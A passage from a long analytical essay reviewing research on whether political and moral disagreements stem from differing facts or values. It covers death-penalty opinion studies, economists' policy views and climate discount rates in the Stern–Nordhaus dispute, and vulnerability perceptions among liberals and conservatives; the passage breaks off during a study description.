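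The small change in opinion is easier to trust than a large one from a one-sided course would be, though the study had no control group. Students who got a third of the questions wrong are also not the informed public that Marshall had in mind. They had chosen to take the class, as had the students in nearly all these studies. People who sign up for a semester on the death penalty may be unusually open to changing their minds about it, or unusually attached to their views.

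One-sided material can also move people in the direction Marshall didn't expect. Kennedy-Kollar and Mandery (2010), in *Testing the Marshall Hypothesis and its antithesis*, gave 187 undergraduates information either for or against the death penalty. Opponents became less opposed, while supporters showed no significant change. Marshall assumed that the relevant facts all counted against executions, so most researchers had tested only whether supporters would change their minds.

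### Four experiments in Japan

*Examining the differential effects of information about the death penalty on retributivists* (Watamura, Ioku and Mukai, 2023) avoided several of these weaknesses. The researchers first asked 8,000 Japanese adults from an internet survey panel for their view of the death penalty. Of these, 44.5% wanted to keep it as retribution, 26.8% as a deterrent and 12% for some other reason. Two weeks later, the researchers recruited supporters from this group and randomly assigned them to read information about the death penalty or to a control condition. The delay matters because someone who has just said that murderers deserve to die will feel some pressure to stay consistent with that answer. Watamura and colleagues ran four experiments, each with new participants, and registered their predictions and methods in advance.

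| Information given to supporters | Effect on support | Did retributivists react differently? |
|---|---|---|
| An essay arguing that executions don't deter crime | No significant change | No significant difference |
| An essay on a man wrongly imprisoned for nine years | Fell | No significant difference |
| "4.1% of murder convictions are false" | Fell | No significant difference |
| A false-conviction rate of 0.027%, 1% or 4.1% | Rose with the rate | Unclear |

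The deterrence essay was a shortened version of the one from Amherst. By Marshall's reasoning, it should have reduced support for the death penalty among people who chose deterrence as their reason, but it didn't. Perhaps they didn't believe the essay, which was only 464 words long, cited American research and gave one side of the argument. Watamura and colleagues didn't check whether it changed anyone's belief about deterrence, so the experiment doesn't show what these supporters would have thought if they had become convinced that executions deter nobody.

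The two experiments on wrongful conviction that went as expected are stronger evidence against the third claim, because support fell and retributivists seemed to move as much as everyone else. But the groups were small. In the deterrence experiment, for example, each of the four groups had 51 to 67 people after exclusions. Groups this small can miss a moderate difference between retributivists and others, so these results fit a D of zero but don't rule out a modest D.

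The fourth experiment makes the evidence on error rates hard to interpret. Support for the death penalty among non-retributivists was 60% when they saw no rate, 66% at a rate of 0.027%, 71% at 1% and 75% at 4.1%. Among retributivists it rose from 79% with no rate to 88% at 4.1%. Yet the 4.1% rate had reduced support in the third experiment. If support rose because participants had expected courts to make even more mistakes, 0.027% should have raised it more than 4.1% did. Watamura and colleagues suggest that supporters felt someone was trying to change their minds and became more committed to their view. They also write that the 0.027% figure weakened support among non-retributivists, although their percentages show it rising.

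All tests of the third claim depend on people knowing why they support the death penalty. If retributivists pick "deterrence" because it sounds more respectable than revenge, researchers will put them in the wrong group, and the two groups will react alike because both contain retributivists.

### Whether people would change sides

Older evidence suggests that the stated reasons are unreliable. In *Public Opinion and Capital Punishment*, Ellsworth and Ross (1983) surveyed 500 people in Northern California, of whom 58.8% favoured the death penalty and 30.8% opposed it. Respondents knew little about how it works. They tended to endorse every listed reason that supported their side, as we would expect if they had chosen a side first and found reasons afterwards.

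Ellsworth and Ross also asked people to suppose that their beliefs about deterrence were wrong, and respondents generally said this would not affect their attitude toward the death penalty. Taken at face value, their answers imply that correcting the deterrence figures would not end the disagreement, whatever the true figures are. In the drug-use site example, this would be like A and B giving no weight to the number of lives saved.

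But the survey asked about reasons and about the hypothetical case close together, which pressures people to give consistent answers. Watamura and colleagues tried to avoid this pressure with a two-week delay. A better test is to change what people believe about deterrence and then see whether their opinion of the death penalty changes.

### Reading the same studies

The psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper tried something like this in 1979, and their result suggested that shared evidence could make disagreement worse. They chose 24 Stanford students who strongly supported the death penalty and 24 who strongly opposed it. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. The students saw the results first, then the methods, some criticisms and the researchers' replies.

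Each side found fault with the study it disliked. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the study that found deterrence 3.1 points better conducted than the other study, while opponents rated it 1.8 points worse. After reading the same two studies, the two sides reported moving further apart, supporters by 1.5 points in favour of the death penalty and opponents by 1.7 points against it.

Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got much the same results. They nonetheless rejected the original conclusion, because replications that compared people's answers before and after reading have not found the two sides moving apart, and because people who describe how their own views have changed may just be restating which side they are on. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993), for instance, found polarisation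 on capital punishment in the changes that people reported. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that some people do become more extreme after reading mixed evidence, but not often.

The other problem was that every student in 1979 read both studies, so no one could tell what effect each study had. Guess and Coppock randomly assigned nearly 700 people to read two studies finding deterrence, two finding none, or a mixture. On average, both supporters and opponents of the death penalty shifted their views in the direction of the evidence they read.

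The finding that people rate studies more favorably when they agree with the results has held up well, but the finding that mixed evidence moves their views further apart has not. Even the unequal ratings may be reasonable, because someone who already has good evidence that executions deter murder has grounds to suspect a flaw in a study that finds otherwise. Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization* that even people who evaluate evidence without bias can end up disagreeing more.

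Guess and Coppock's appendix separates belief in deterrence from support for the death penalty, so it has the most useful numbers for Marshall's prediction. Both are on seven-point scales, and the estimates adjust for people's earlier answers. Each study that found deterrence raised liberals' belief in it by 0.30 points but their support for the death penalty by only 0.01. Each study that found no deterrence lowered conservatives' belief by 0.50 points and their support by 0.26.

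The liberals' opposition thus hardly seemed to depend on deterrence, since they accepted some of the evidence for it without becoming more supportive of executions. The conservatives' support did depend on it to some extent, which suggests that Ellsworth and Ross's respondents underestimated how far evidence would move them. There were only 121 conservatives, so the ratio of 0.26 to 0.50 is rough. Still, two studies against deterrence would move conservatives about 0.5 points and liberals about 0.1 in the same direction, while the groups stood more than two points apart. Much stronger evidence would presumably close more of the gap, but only if executions don't in fact deter. Evidence that they do would not change most of the liberals' views on the death penalty.

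This research also gives reason to doubt that the fourth Japanese experiment found a real backlash. Guess and Coppock found none in three experiments, on gun control, the minimum wage and the death penalty. In *Revisiting white backlash*, Butler, Nyhan and colleagues failed to reproduce a well-known result in which white Americans became more supportive of the death penalty after learning that it falls disproportionately on Black people. *Confronting Core Issues* used the language model GPT-3 to write arguments against positions that each participant held deeply. People hardened their views only when the arguments were contentious and vitriolic, unlike a bare statistic about false convictions.

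### Why wrongful convictions can matter to a retributivist

Information about innocent prisoners reduced support for the death penalty in two of the Japanese experiments, while the essay on deterrence had no detectable effect. A 2001 study by Eric Lambert and Alan Clarke may have found the same contrast among Americans. Harmon and colleagues describe it that way, but Watamura and colleagues cite it as a case where information about deterrence reduced support. *Executing the Innocent*, another American study, found that information about innocence reduced support among everyone from the strongest supporters to the weakest, and many of its participants were probably retributivists. In one of Bohm's early courses, students changed their views on racial discrimination, arbitrary sentencing and the risk of executing the innocent, but their views on retribution and deterrence stayed much the same.

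One explanation is that retribution also depends on a fact, whether the people executed are guilty. Someone who believes that murderers deserve death can support executing them without evidence that it deters crime, but the same belief in desert condemns executing people who are innocent.

Suppose that a retributivist counts each deserved execution as 1 and each undeserved one as −k. If a share e of the people executed are innocent, this person approves of the death penalty when

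1 − e > k × e, or equivalently k < (1 − e)/e.

Let k be how many times as bad the retributivist thinks it is to execute an innocent person as it is good to execute a guilty one. At an error rate of 4.1%, the retributivist approves of the death penalty only if k is below about 23. The limit is 99 at an error rate of 1%, and about 3,700 at 0.027%. Someone whose k is 10 would tolerate an error rate of up to about 9%. Wu, in an earlier study that Watamura and colleagues followed, put the error rate at which people turned against the death penalty between 1% and 4.1%. If those people reasoned as this model supposes, their k was between 23 and 99. Marshall's third claim is therefore too broad, because a retributivist who ignores one kind of fact can still have good reason to change sides over another.

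It is less clear that this is why the essay in the second Japanese experiment worked. The story of one man's nine years in prison gives almost no information about how often courts convict the wrong person, and most readers presumably already knew that wrongful convictions happen. Watamura and colleagues suggest that readers imagined themselves in his place. In all four experiments, people with more empathy for criminals were less supportive of the death penalty. The essay may have made readers care more about a risk they already knew of. If so, it changed the value part of their verdict more than the factual part, and an AI adviser that supplied only the error rate might have less effect than a newspaper profile of one prisoner.

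A retributivist troubled by errors also has alternatives to abolition. Harmon and colleagues found that students who knew more about innocence were not significantly more opposed to the death penalty, and suggest that these students may have seen DNA testing as a solution. Someone who takes this view could still support executions while asking for stricter proof in capital cases.

If advisers established that the error rate was exactly 4.1%, a retributivist with a k of 10 would still approve of the death penalty and one with a k of 50 would oppose it. Someone who thinks nobody deserves to be executed would object even if the rate were zero.

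## Economists on taxes, wages and the discount rate

Economic policy looks easier to settle with facts than the death penalty. Some people think executions are wrong whatever they achieve, but hardly anyone feels that way about a payroll tax. People mostly judge taxes and wage laws by their effects on jobs, prices and incomes, which economists try to estimate.

### Friedman's conjecture

Milton Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, distinguished predicting what a policy will do ("positive" economics) from judging whether to adopt it ("normative" economics). He ventured that disinterested citizens in the Western world, and especially in the United States, disagree about economic policy mainly because they predict different consequences. He thought economists could in principle remove such disagreements by making better predictions, but that people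 "can ultimately only fight" over differences in basic values.

Friedman's main example was the minimum wage. He thought nearly everyone in that debate wanted workers to earn a living wage. Supporters predicted that a legal minimum would raise the pay of poor workers without putting more of them out of work. Opponents predicted that so many workers would lose their jobs, or end up in worse ones, that poverty would increase. He explained disputes over trade unions, tariffs, price controls and even socialism in much the same way.

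Friedman limited the conjecture to disinterested citizens, which excludes a restaurant owner who would have to pay the higher wage. He allowed that people who agreed on the economic effects of a minimum wage might still disagree about its social or political effects. He also noted that both laymen and experts are prone to motivated reasoning about economics, and he described the conjecture itself as a factual claim that evidence could overturn.

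If Friedman was right about the minimum wage, economists who expect it to destroy many jobs should tend to oppose it, and any who expect the same job losses should mostly agree on whether to support it, whatever their politics.

### Policies, estimates and values

Fuchs, Krueger and Poterba (1998), in *Economists' Views about Parameters, Values, and Policies*, checked whether economists' opinions fit this pattern. In the summer of 1996 they wrote to specialists at the 40 American universities with the leading economics departments. They heard back from 65 labour economists (39% of those they approached) and 69 public economists (66%), who study taxes and government spending.

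Each economist rated six or seven policies by marking a line between "strongly oppose" and "strongly favor", and the researchers converted each mark to a score from 0 to 100. The economists also estimated quantities that bear on those policies, such as how many teenagers would lose their jobs if the minimum wage rose. They then answered four questions about values: whether the government should redistribute more income, whether it should do so if redistribution caused no economic distortion, how it should weigh equity against efficiency, and how it should weigh individual against social responsibility.

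The economists disagreed about almost every policy. Scores for a typical proposal varied about as much as they would have if everyone had picked a score at random. At least three-quarters of respondents took the same side on only one of the 13 proposals, a 25-cent increase in the gasoline tax.

They disagreed about the numbers too. The median labour economist thought a 10% rise in the minimum wage would reduce teenage employment by 1%, but a quarter expected a fall of 3% or more, and another quarter expected no fall. So their factual disagreements could have explained their disagreement over policy.

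To see whether it did, Fuchs and colleagues estimated an equation for each proposal:

support = b₀ + b₁ × (values) + b₂ × (estimates) + error.

Here "values" combines the four value answers into one score, which is higher for economists further to the left, and "estimates" covers the quantities that seemed relevant to the proposal. They then fitted the equation twice more, once with only the values and once with only the estimates. The table gives the share of the variation in support that each version accounts for (its R²). At 100%, the equation would predict every economist's support exactly.

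| Proposal | Estimates alone | Values alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.15 | 2.5% | 50.7% | 50.7% |
| Raise welfare benefits (labour economists) | 3.7% | 47.1% | 51.3% |
| End a federal affirmative action programme | 19.7% | 28.4% | 36.3% |
| Raise the gasoline tax | 0.5% | 21.0% | 23.2% |
| Expand tax-favoured retirement accounts | 17.8% | 18.6% | 31.3% |
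| Fund schools from state rather than local taxes | 23.7% | 11.0% | 26.6% |

Friedman's own example, the minimum wage, counts strongly against his view. Economists' estimates of how many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate barely predicted whether they supported one, and did not improve the prediction at all once their values were known.

The coefficient on values was 1.05, so an economist 10 points further left supported the increase by about 10 points more, assuming values were scored from 0 to 100, as the published averages imply. Among the labour economists, Democrats averaged 62 on the value questions and Republicans 32, a gap that corresponds to more than 30 points of support. An economist who expected an extra 3% of teenage jobs to disappear supported the increase by only 0.2 points less with values held fixed, or 3.5 points less without. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable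 from zero. In another survey of labour economists, in 1996, Robert Whaples did find less support among those who expected larger job losses, but he didn't control for values.

School funding fits Friedman's conjecture much better. Economists who expected state funding to raise test scores tended to favour it, and each extra percentage point of expected improvement was associated with 2.4 more points of support. Once Fuchs and colleagues controlled for these expectations, economists' values made no statistically clear difference to their support.

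In a rough average of the published figures for all 13 proposals, adding the estimates to an equation that already has the values raises the explained share of the variation by about 6 percentage points, while adding the values to an equation that already has the estimates raises it by about 22. The full equations still leave roughly two-thirds of the variation unexplained. That remainder could be random noise, or values or factual beliefs that nobody asked about. If it is factual beliefs, Friedman might still be right.

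### Facts the survey could have missed

One reason for doubt is that the estimates were noisy, and this kind of noise makes a belief look less important than it is. When Fuchs and colleagues asked what share of wealth the richest 1% of households own, which they thought was a straightforward question, the middle half of the answers ran from 20% to 50%. The range was wide partly because respondents could reasonably include pensions or leave them out.

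We can work out how much noise it would take to rescue Friedman. Random error shrinks a correlation according to

observed correlation = true correlation × √(share of the variation that is real).

Among labour economists, policy opinions had a typical correlation of 0.53 with values, but only 0.19 with the estimates that ought to bear on them. Noise in the estimates could explain the whole gap only if about 13% of their variation reflected real differences in what the economists believed. Fuchs and colleagues calculated that for one quantity, how much men's working hours respond to pay, different readings of the question explained less than a fifth of the variation in answers. Correcting for that much noise would raise 0.19 only to about 0.21. Other questions may have been more ambiguous, but they would have to be far more ambiguous to explain the gap.

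A more serious problem is that the researchers asked about so few facts. For the gasoline tax, the equation included only how sharply drivers cut back when gasoline gets more expensive. A large cutback makes the tax more appealing to someone who supports it because it reduces pollution, but less appealing to someone who supports it as a way to raise money with little disruption. If the survey contained both kinds of economist, their reactions would partly cancel out, and the estimate would seem not to affect support for the tax even if it affected every economist's view. This might be why it explained only 0.5% of the variation. It also means that an AI adviser could settle how drivers respond, and change the minds of both kinds of economist, without bringing them closer to agreement.

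Fuchs and colleagues also suspected that answers to the value questions partly reflected factual beliefs. An economist may want more redistribution because they believe it reduces crime or keeps families together. This is the reverse of Smyth's worry that descriptive words can conceal moral judgements. If many economists answered the value questions for such factual reasons, then factual beliefs explain some of the variation that the equations attribute to values.

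When the economists supposed that redistribution would cause no economic distortion, labour economists' answers moved about 12 points towards more redistribution and public economists' about 16. Their answers to the ordinary question were therefore partly predictions about economic costs. But the economists still disagreed even when they supposed no distortion. The standard deviation of their answers rose from 23 to 26 points among labour economists and fell from 21 to 19 among public economists. They may have been making different assumptions about crime and families, though not about economic distortion, the cost economists argue over most.

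Economists' values could also influence their estimates. The two were weakly correlated, and more often than expected by chance. An economist who likes unions may find it easier to believe that unions make firms more productive. In that case, even the 6 points that the estimates add overstate the effect of correcting them, because the economist would still support unions without that belief.

Fuchs and colleagues found one sign that thinking about facts can affect a verdict. They randomly chose half the labour economists to receive the factual questions before the policy ones. This group supported higher welfare benefits less, even after the researchers adjusted for views on redistribution. The order made no significant difference to answers on the other policy questions.

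### Where the evidence is plentiful

*Views among Economists* (Gordon and Dahl, 2013) found much more agreement among economists than this. It studied a panel that the University of Chicago's business school had recruited from seven top economics departments. Panel members regularly say whether they agree with a statement about a current economic question. Across 80 statements, only 6% of answers contradicted the prevailing view, and on 32 of the statements none did.

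This is a generous way to measure consensus, because about a quarter of the answers were "uncertain" and it doesn't count those as disagreement. If we count every departure from the most common answer, the figure is 30%. Still, agreement depended on evidence. Topics with a large literature had 25 percentage points fewer uncertain answers and 8 points fewer contrary ones than topics on which economists had published nothing. The most divisive statement was that fracking would significantly boost American exports, a question with little research and no obvious party line.

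Gordon and Dahl also looked for liberal and conservative camps and found none. Even two members who had worked in Washington for opposite parties were no more likely to disagree than any other pair. Bet On It's *An Amazing Consensus among Economists* objects that a hand-picked panel of 41 can't represent the whole profession. In a broader survey, 49.3% of economics professors opposed raising the minimum wage, and economists who voted Democratic often answered quite differently from those who voted Republican.

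The panel's agreement is compatible with what Fuchs and colleagues found. The two statements that Gordon and Dahl describe in detail are both predictions, and economists can agree that a policy would increase growth and still disagree about whether to adopt it. In an earlier survey by Fuchs, fifty leading health economists largely agreed about what makes people healthy and what drives spending, but they disagreed considerably about health policy. Their small factual disagreements seemed to play no part in their disagreement about policy.

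The economist H. Gregg Lewis spent many years reconciling studies of how much unions raise their members' pay, which is roughly what one would want an AI adviser to do for every disputed number. By 1996, the middle half of the labour economists surveyed by Fuchs and colleagues put the effect between 10% and 15%. They agreed much more closely on this than on almost anything else in the survey. But when they scored a proposal to make unions easier to form, the middle half of their scores ran from 24 to 65. Lewis hadn't settled every relevant fact, since they still disagreed about whether unions raise productivity. Still, an ordinary amount of disagreement about unions remained after he had settled the best-known one.

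### What a dollar in a hundred years is worth

Researchers have to infer from a survey how much economists' disagreement over the minimum wage comes from facts and how much from values. The discount rate is unusual because economists have a formula that separates the two.

A discount rate is the yearly percentage by which one marks down future costs and benefits to compare them with present ones. At 2%, a loss of $1,000 billion in 100 years counts as a loss of about $138 billion today. Small changes in the rate matter a great deal for climate policy, because most of the costs come early and most of the benefits come late. New York State, for example, raised its estimate of the damage done by a metric ton of carbon dioxide from $40 to $125 by discounting at 2% instead of 3% (Nesje, Drupp and colleagues, *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*).

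The formula needs three assumptions. People's average consumption grows at a steady rate g, so if it is c today, it will be c × e^(gt) in t years. An extra dollar does less good for someone who is already rich, and its value is proportional to c^(−η). If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to a person who consumes twice as much; if η is 2, it is worth a quarter as much. Finally, we mark down well-being itself at a rate δ per year, just because it comes later. Compared with an extra dollar today, an extra dollar in t years is then worth

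e^(−δt) × (c × e^(gt))^(−η) / c^(−η) = e^(−(δ + ηg)t).

Its value therefore falls each year at the rate

r = δ + ηg.

Economists call this the simple Ramsey rule, after Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928. Under this rule, we may discount the future because we care less about later people (δ), or because we expect them to be richer than we are and so to need the money less (ηg).

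Growth over the next century is a factual matter, though nobody knows what it will be. How much less to care about later people (δ) and how much less a dollar matters when it goes to someone rich (η) are ethical questions, though economists sometimes bring facts into them. Some include in δ the chance that a catastrophe wipes out the people who would have benefited. Others estimate δ and η from how people save and invest. An adviser could measure people's saving behaviour very precisely, but a government would still have to decide whether to treat future generations the way people treat their own retirement. The Ramsey rule also doesn't cover how to value a future with more or fewer people in it, which is a question for population ethics.

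### Stern and Nordhaus

The best-known dispute over these terms followed the *Stern Review*, Nicholas Stern's 2007 report on the economics of climate change. It argued from ethical principles for a low discount rate and called for urgent action. William Nordhaus, who later won the Nobel prize, wanted a rate in line with the returns people earn on investments, which implied a much slower start.

The first two rows below give the figures from a common summary of the dispute. The other two show what happens when one economist accepts the other's growth forecast but keeps his own δ and η.

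| | δ | η | g | Discount rate | Value today of losing $1,000 billion in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $249 billion |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $4.7 billion |
| Stern with Nordhaus's growth | 0.1% | 1 | 2% | 2.1% | $125 billion |
| Nordhaus with Stern's growth | 1.5% | 2 | 1.3% | 4.1% | $18 billion |

Stern's figure for the loss is 53 times Nordhaus's. The ratio falls to about 26 if both accept 2% growth, and to about 14 if both accept 1.3%. These numbers probably exaggerate the original gap. *Discounting disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) confirms 1.4% for Stern but puts Nordhaus's long-term rate at 4.5%, which his δ and η would give if growth were 1.5%. At 4.5% the loss is worth about $12 billion today, and Stern's figure is about 20 times that.

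Agreeing about growth narrows the dispute but leaves most of it. The gap between Stern's discount rate of 1.4% and Nordhaus's 5.5% is 4.1 percentage points. It shrinks by 0.7 points if Stern adopts Nordhaus's growth forecast and by 1.4 points if Nordhaus adopts Stern's, because Nordhaus's η is twice Stern's and the same change in forecast therefore moves his discount rate twice as much. The same complication arose in the drug-use site example once A and B gave different weights to a life.

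The faster the economy grows, the further apart Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates are. With no growth, the rates would be 0.1% and 1.5%, and Stern's figure would be only four times Nordhaus's. For the rates to match, consumption would have to shrink by 1.4% a year, leaving people after a century with about a quarter of what they have now. So the facts could in principle reconcile Stern and Nordhaus, but only if the future were much poorer than either of them expected.

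Whether Stern and Nordhaus disagree about a policy depends on its cost. Suppose a policy would prevent the whole $1,000 billion loss. If it costs $50 billion now, Stern approves and Nordhaus objects, and they still disagree if both accept the same growth forecast, whether 1.3% or 2%. If it costs $10 billion, they disagree at first, but Nordhaus also approves if both accept 1.3%. If it costs $200 billion, they again disagree at first, but Stern also objects if both accept 2%. An adviser that settled the growth rate would therefore end their disagreement about some very cheap policies or some very expensive ones, depending on the rate, but they would still disagree about policies with costs in between.

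### Two hundred experts and one number

Stern and Nordhaus were at opposite ends of the debate, and most economists who study discounting are between them. In 2014 Drupp and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published on the subject in leading journals. They used replies from 197 experts, of whom 185 gave numbers. The experts recommended values for the discount rate and each part of the Ramsey rule over a horizon of more than 100 years.

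| | Average | Median | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth (g) | 1.7% | 1.6% | −2% | 5% |
| Discount on later well-being (δ) | 1.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 8% |
| How fast a dollar loses value with wealth (η) | 1.35 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Recommended discount rate | 2.3% | 2% | 0% | 10% |

If we plug these answers into the Ramsey rule and treat them as independent, differences over growth produce about a quarter of the variation in the resulting discount rates, and differences over δ and η produce the rest. By this estimate, settling the growth forecast would leave most of the experts' disagreement in place.

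However, most of the experts didn't use the simple Ramsey rule. Only 36 recommended the rate that their own answers implied, and on average the whole group recommended a rate 1.2 percentage points lower. Many explained why. Growth is uncertain, and it makes sense to save more when the future might turn out badly. Natural goods such as clean rivers may become scarcer as other goods become plentiful, so future damage to them should count for more. Experts who raised this point recommended rates about one percentage point below the others. These considerations are largely factual, so the calculation from the Ramsey rule probably understates how much of the disagreement better information could resolve.

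The experts also disagreed about how much ethics should matter. On average they gave 62% of the weight to justice towards future generations and 38% to the returns that investors can expect. Someone who gave all the weight to returns would typically recommend a discount rate two percentage points higher than someone who gave it all to justice. A loss 100 years from now is valued about seven times as highly today at a rate of 1% as at 3%, and a better forecast of returns wouldn't settle how much weight returns deserve.

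Drupp and colleagues then asked each expert for the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending. A 2% rate fell within that range for 77% of them, Stern's rate for 58%, and Nordhaus's for 31%. Many experts who disagreed about what we owe to the future could therefore have recommended the same rate.

Part of the reason is that the experts accepted wide ranges of rates, on average from 1.1% to 4.1%. Those limits correspond to valuing the $1,000 billion loss at about $330 billion and $17 billion. People who accept such wide ranges will fairly easily find a rate they all accept. But knowing that they can is still useful, because a government has to choose one rate, and a list of each expert's favourite rate would have suggested deadlock.

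### The philosophers' reasons

Economists have no special training in ethics, so the same researchers repeated the survey with philosophers who had written about discounting. They published the results in *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons* (Nesje, Drupp and Freeman, 2023). According to the University of Copenhagen's *Philosophers agree with economists on climate action*, they could find only 46 such philosophers in the world. Of these, 29 replied, and almost half of them gave no discount rate. Among those who stated an acceptable range, 91% included 2% in it.

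As a group, the philosophers gave more equal weight to people living at different times. In Nesje and colleagues' earlier working paper, the philosophers' median δ was zero, against 0.5% for the economists. Their median η was also higher, at 1.3 against 1, though with so few replies this difference could easily be chance. A lower δ justifies more sacrifice for the future, while a higher η justifies less if future people will be richer. The two differences largely cancelled out, and the average recommended discount rate was 2.27% in both groups.

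Nesje and colleagues also put the views of the median economist and the median philosopher into DICE, a model that Nordhaus developed to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. With either set of views, an updated version of the model projected warming of around 1.4°C by 2100 and estimated the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at slightly more than $200.

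The Ramsey rule explains why the results were so close. The economist's values in this exercise were a δ of 0.5% and an η of 1, which give a discount rate of 0.5% + g. The philosopher's were 0.075% and 1.25, which give 0.075% + 1.25g. The two rates are equal when g is 1.7%, the average growth forecast in the economists' survey. If growth were zero, the economist would value the $1,000 billion loss at $607 billion and the philosopher at $928 billion, so they would disagree about any policy costing between those amounts.

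This differs from Mongin's bridge, where people agreed because they believed different things. The economists and philosophers made similar forecasts, so learning one another's beliefs wouldn't disturb their agreement. A large change in the forecast might, and one philosopher warned that climate change could make growth negative.

The philosophers also gave reasons that the model can't represent. One wanted an η of zero for wrongful harm to future generations, in which they included climate change, and an η of 1.5 for everything else. Such harm would then count equally whether its victims were rich or poor. Another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people nearer and dearer to us. Several preferred to think about rights, duties or sustainability instead of adding up well-being. The economists who were unhappy with the Ramsey rule mostly wanted to improve the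 calculation, by modelling uncertainty or the scarcity of natural goods. The path that came out of DICE follows from the median answers of the minority of philosophers who were willing to give numbers, and some of the others reject the model, so the philosophers as a group didn't endorse that path.

Even so, people can act together without sharing values or waiting for a philosopher to prove which values are correct, though Friedman thought they could only fight over basic values. Most of these experts could accept a discount rate of 2%, and at that rate a $100 billion policy to prevent the $1,000 billion loss is worth its cost. Someone who thinks we have a duty not to harm later generations can support the same policy without discounting anything.

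They would disagree if the government proposed to let the damage happen and invest the $100 billion for future generations instead. At a return of 3% a year, the fund would grow to about $1,900 billion in a century. An economist who only compares totals would prefer the fund, as long as the money reached the people who suffered the damage or others who needed it as much. The philosopher who regards climate change as a wrongful harm could accept these figures and still object that paying people afterwards doesn't make it right to harm them.

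## Liberals and conservatives on who is vulnerable to harm

Economists who disagree about the discount rate have a formula that separates growth forecasts from ethics. Liberals and conservatives in the United States have no comparable formula for abortion, policing or immigration, and psychologists disagree about what divides the two sides. Some think liberals and conservatives weigh basic moral values differently. Others think both judge an act by the harm it does but disagree about who is vulnerable to harm. If the second group of psychologists is right, and beliefs about vulnerability are factual, an AI adviser could do a lot to reduce political conflict.

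### Different weights or different victims

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and other psychologists developed moral foundations theory, which holds that moral judgement draws on at least five kinds of intuition: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Liberals rely mostly on care and fairness, while conservatives also give considerable weight to the other three. *Spanning our differences*, an article on moral disagreement in medicine, says that in Haidt's view opponents often disagree about the relative weight of each foundation. Two people could then agree on all the facts about a teenager swearing at a police officer and still disagree about how wrong it was, because only one of them thinks disrespect for authority is bad in itself.

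According to the theory of dyadic morality, which the psychologist Kurt Gray helped develop, everyone bases moral judgments on harm. "Dyadic" refers to a pair, someone who intentionally does harm and someone vulnerable who suffers it. The more clearly an act seems to involve such a pair, the more immoral it seems. On this theory, conservatives condemn the teenager more harshly because they are more inclined to see the officer as a victim.

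### Twelve studies of vulnerability

Womick, Kubin and colleagues (2026), in *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, defend the dyadic explanation with twelve studies. An earlier version, *Moral Disagreement across Politics is Explained by Different Assumptions*, by Womick, Goya-Tocchetto and colleagues, gives detailed results for most of them. The researchers asked Americans to rate, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (completely), whether various targets were "especially vulnerable" to harm, mistreatment and victimization. The average of a person's three ratings is their "assumption of vulnerability" about that target. The researchers included the word "especially" because nearly everyone agrees that ordinary people can be hurt, so without it everybody would have received top scores.

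The researchers sorted twelve targets into four groups. The table gives the results from a study of 932 people, who also judged scenarios such as someone burning a Bible for fun or reporting a family of illegal immigrants to the police. The last column shows how much vulnerability ratings helped predict those judgements after the researchers accounted for people's ideology and moral foundations scores.

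| Group | Targets | Average rating | Who rated it higher | Extra variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | Rainforests, coral reefs, the Earth | 4.06 | Liberals | 10 points |
| "The othered" | Undocumented immigrants, Muslims, transgender people | 3.87 | Liberals | 5 points |
| The powerful | Authority figures, state troopers, corporate leaders | 2.45 | Conservatives | 2 points |
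| The divine | God, Jesus, the Bible | 1.78 | Conservatives | 4 points |

Liberals and conservatives disagree less about which groups are more vulnerable to harm than about how much more vulnerable they are. Dolan (2026) reports in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality* that even people at the political extremes agreed that immigrants and transgender people are more vulnerable than police officers and chief executives. But liberals saw a huge gap between these groups, much larger than the one conservatives saw.

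Another study, by Womick and colleagues, shows how far perceptions of vulnerability might account for the political divide. Its 400 participants judged six scenarios, three meant to bother liberals more, such as a florist refusing to work with a gay couple, and three meant to bother conservatives more, such as students burning the American flag. When the researchers predicted judgements of the first three from ideology alone, ideology's standardised coefficient was 0.47 (ignoring the sign). It fell to 0.29 when they added the vulnerability ratings. For the other three, it fell from 0.39 to 0.26.

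Taken at face value, these equations imply that complete agreement about vulnerability would leave 62% of the divide between liberals and conservatives over the first set of scenarios and 67% over the second. As in the survey of economists, noisy answers and missing questions could make those figures too high. They could also be too low, because some people may describe the flag as vulnerable because they already condemn burning it.

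The published paper reports that vulnerability usually explains the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations do. Dolan writes that in a direct comparison with 484 participants and eight political issues, vulnerability was a much stronger predictor on issues involving the environment and marginalised groups. But the comparison may favour vulnerability because its questions name specific targets. A question about whether the Bible is vulnerable has an advantage in predicting views on burning one over a moral foundations questionnaire, which asks mostly about broader concerns, such as compassion for people who are suffering. In a further study, 403 people rated abstract definitions of the four groups instead of specific targets, and the political differences in vulnerability ratings persisted. This makes it less likely that people were just reacting to words like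 "immigrants", though it doesn't show that the abstract ratings predict judgements equally well.

### The executive in the garage

The researchers also tried to change people's assumptions. They told 506 people about Nicole French, the head of an investment bank, who is walking to her car at dusk. James Smith, a homeless man at the garage entrance, asks her for money, and she hurries past. One group then wrote a few sentences about how the executive could be vulnerable, another wrote about how the homeless man could be, and a control group wrote nothing.

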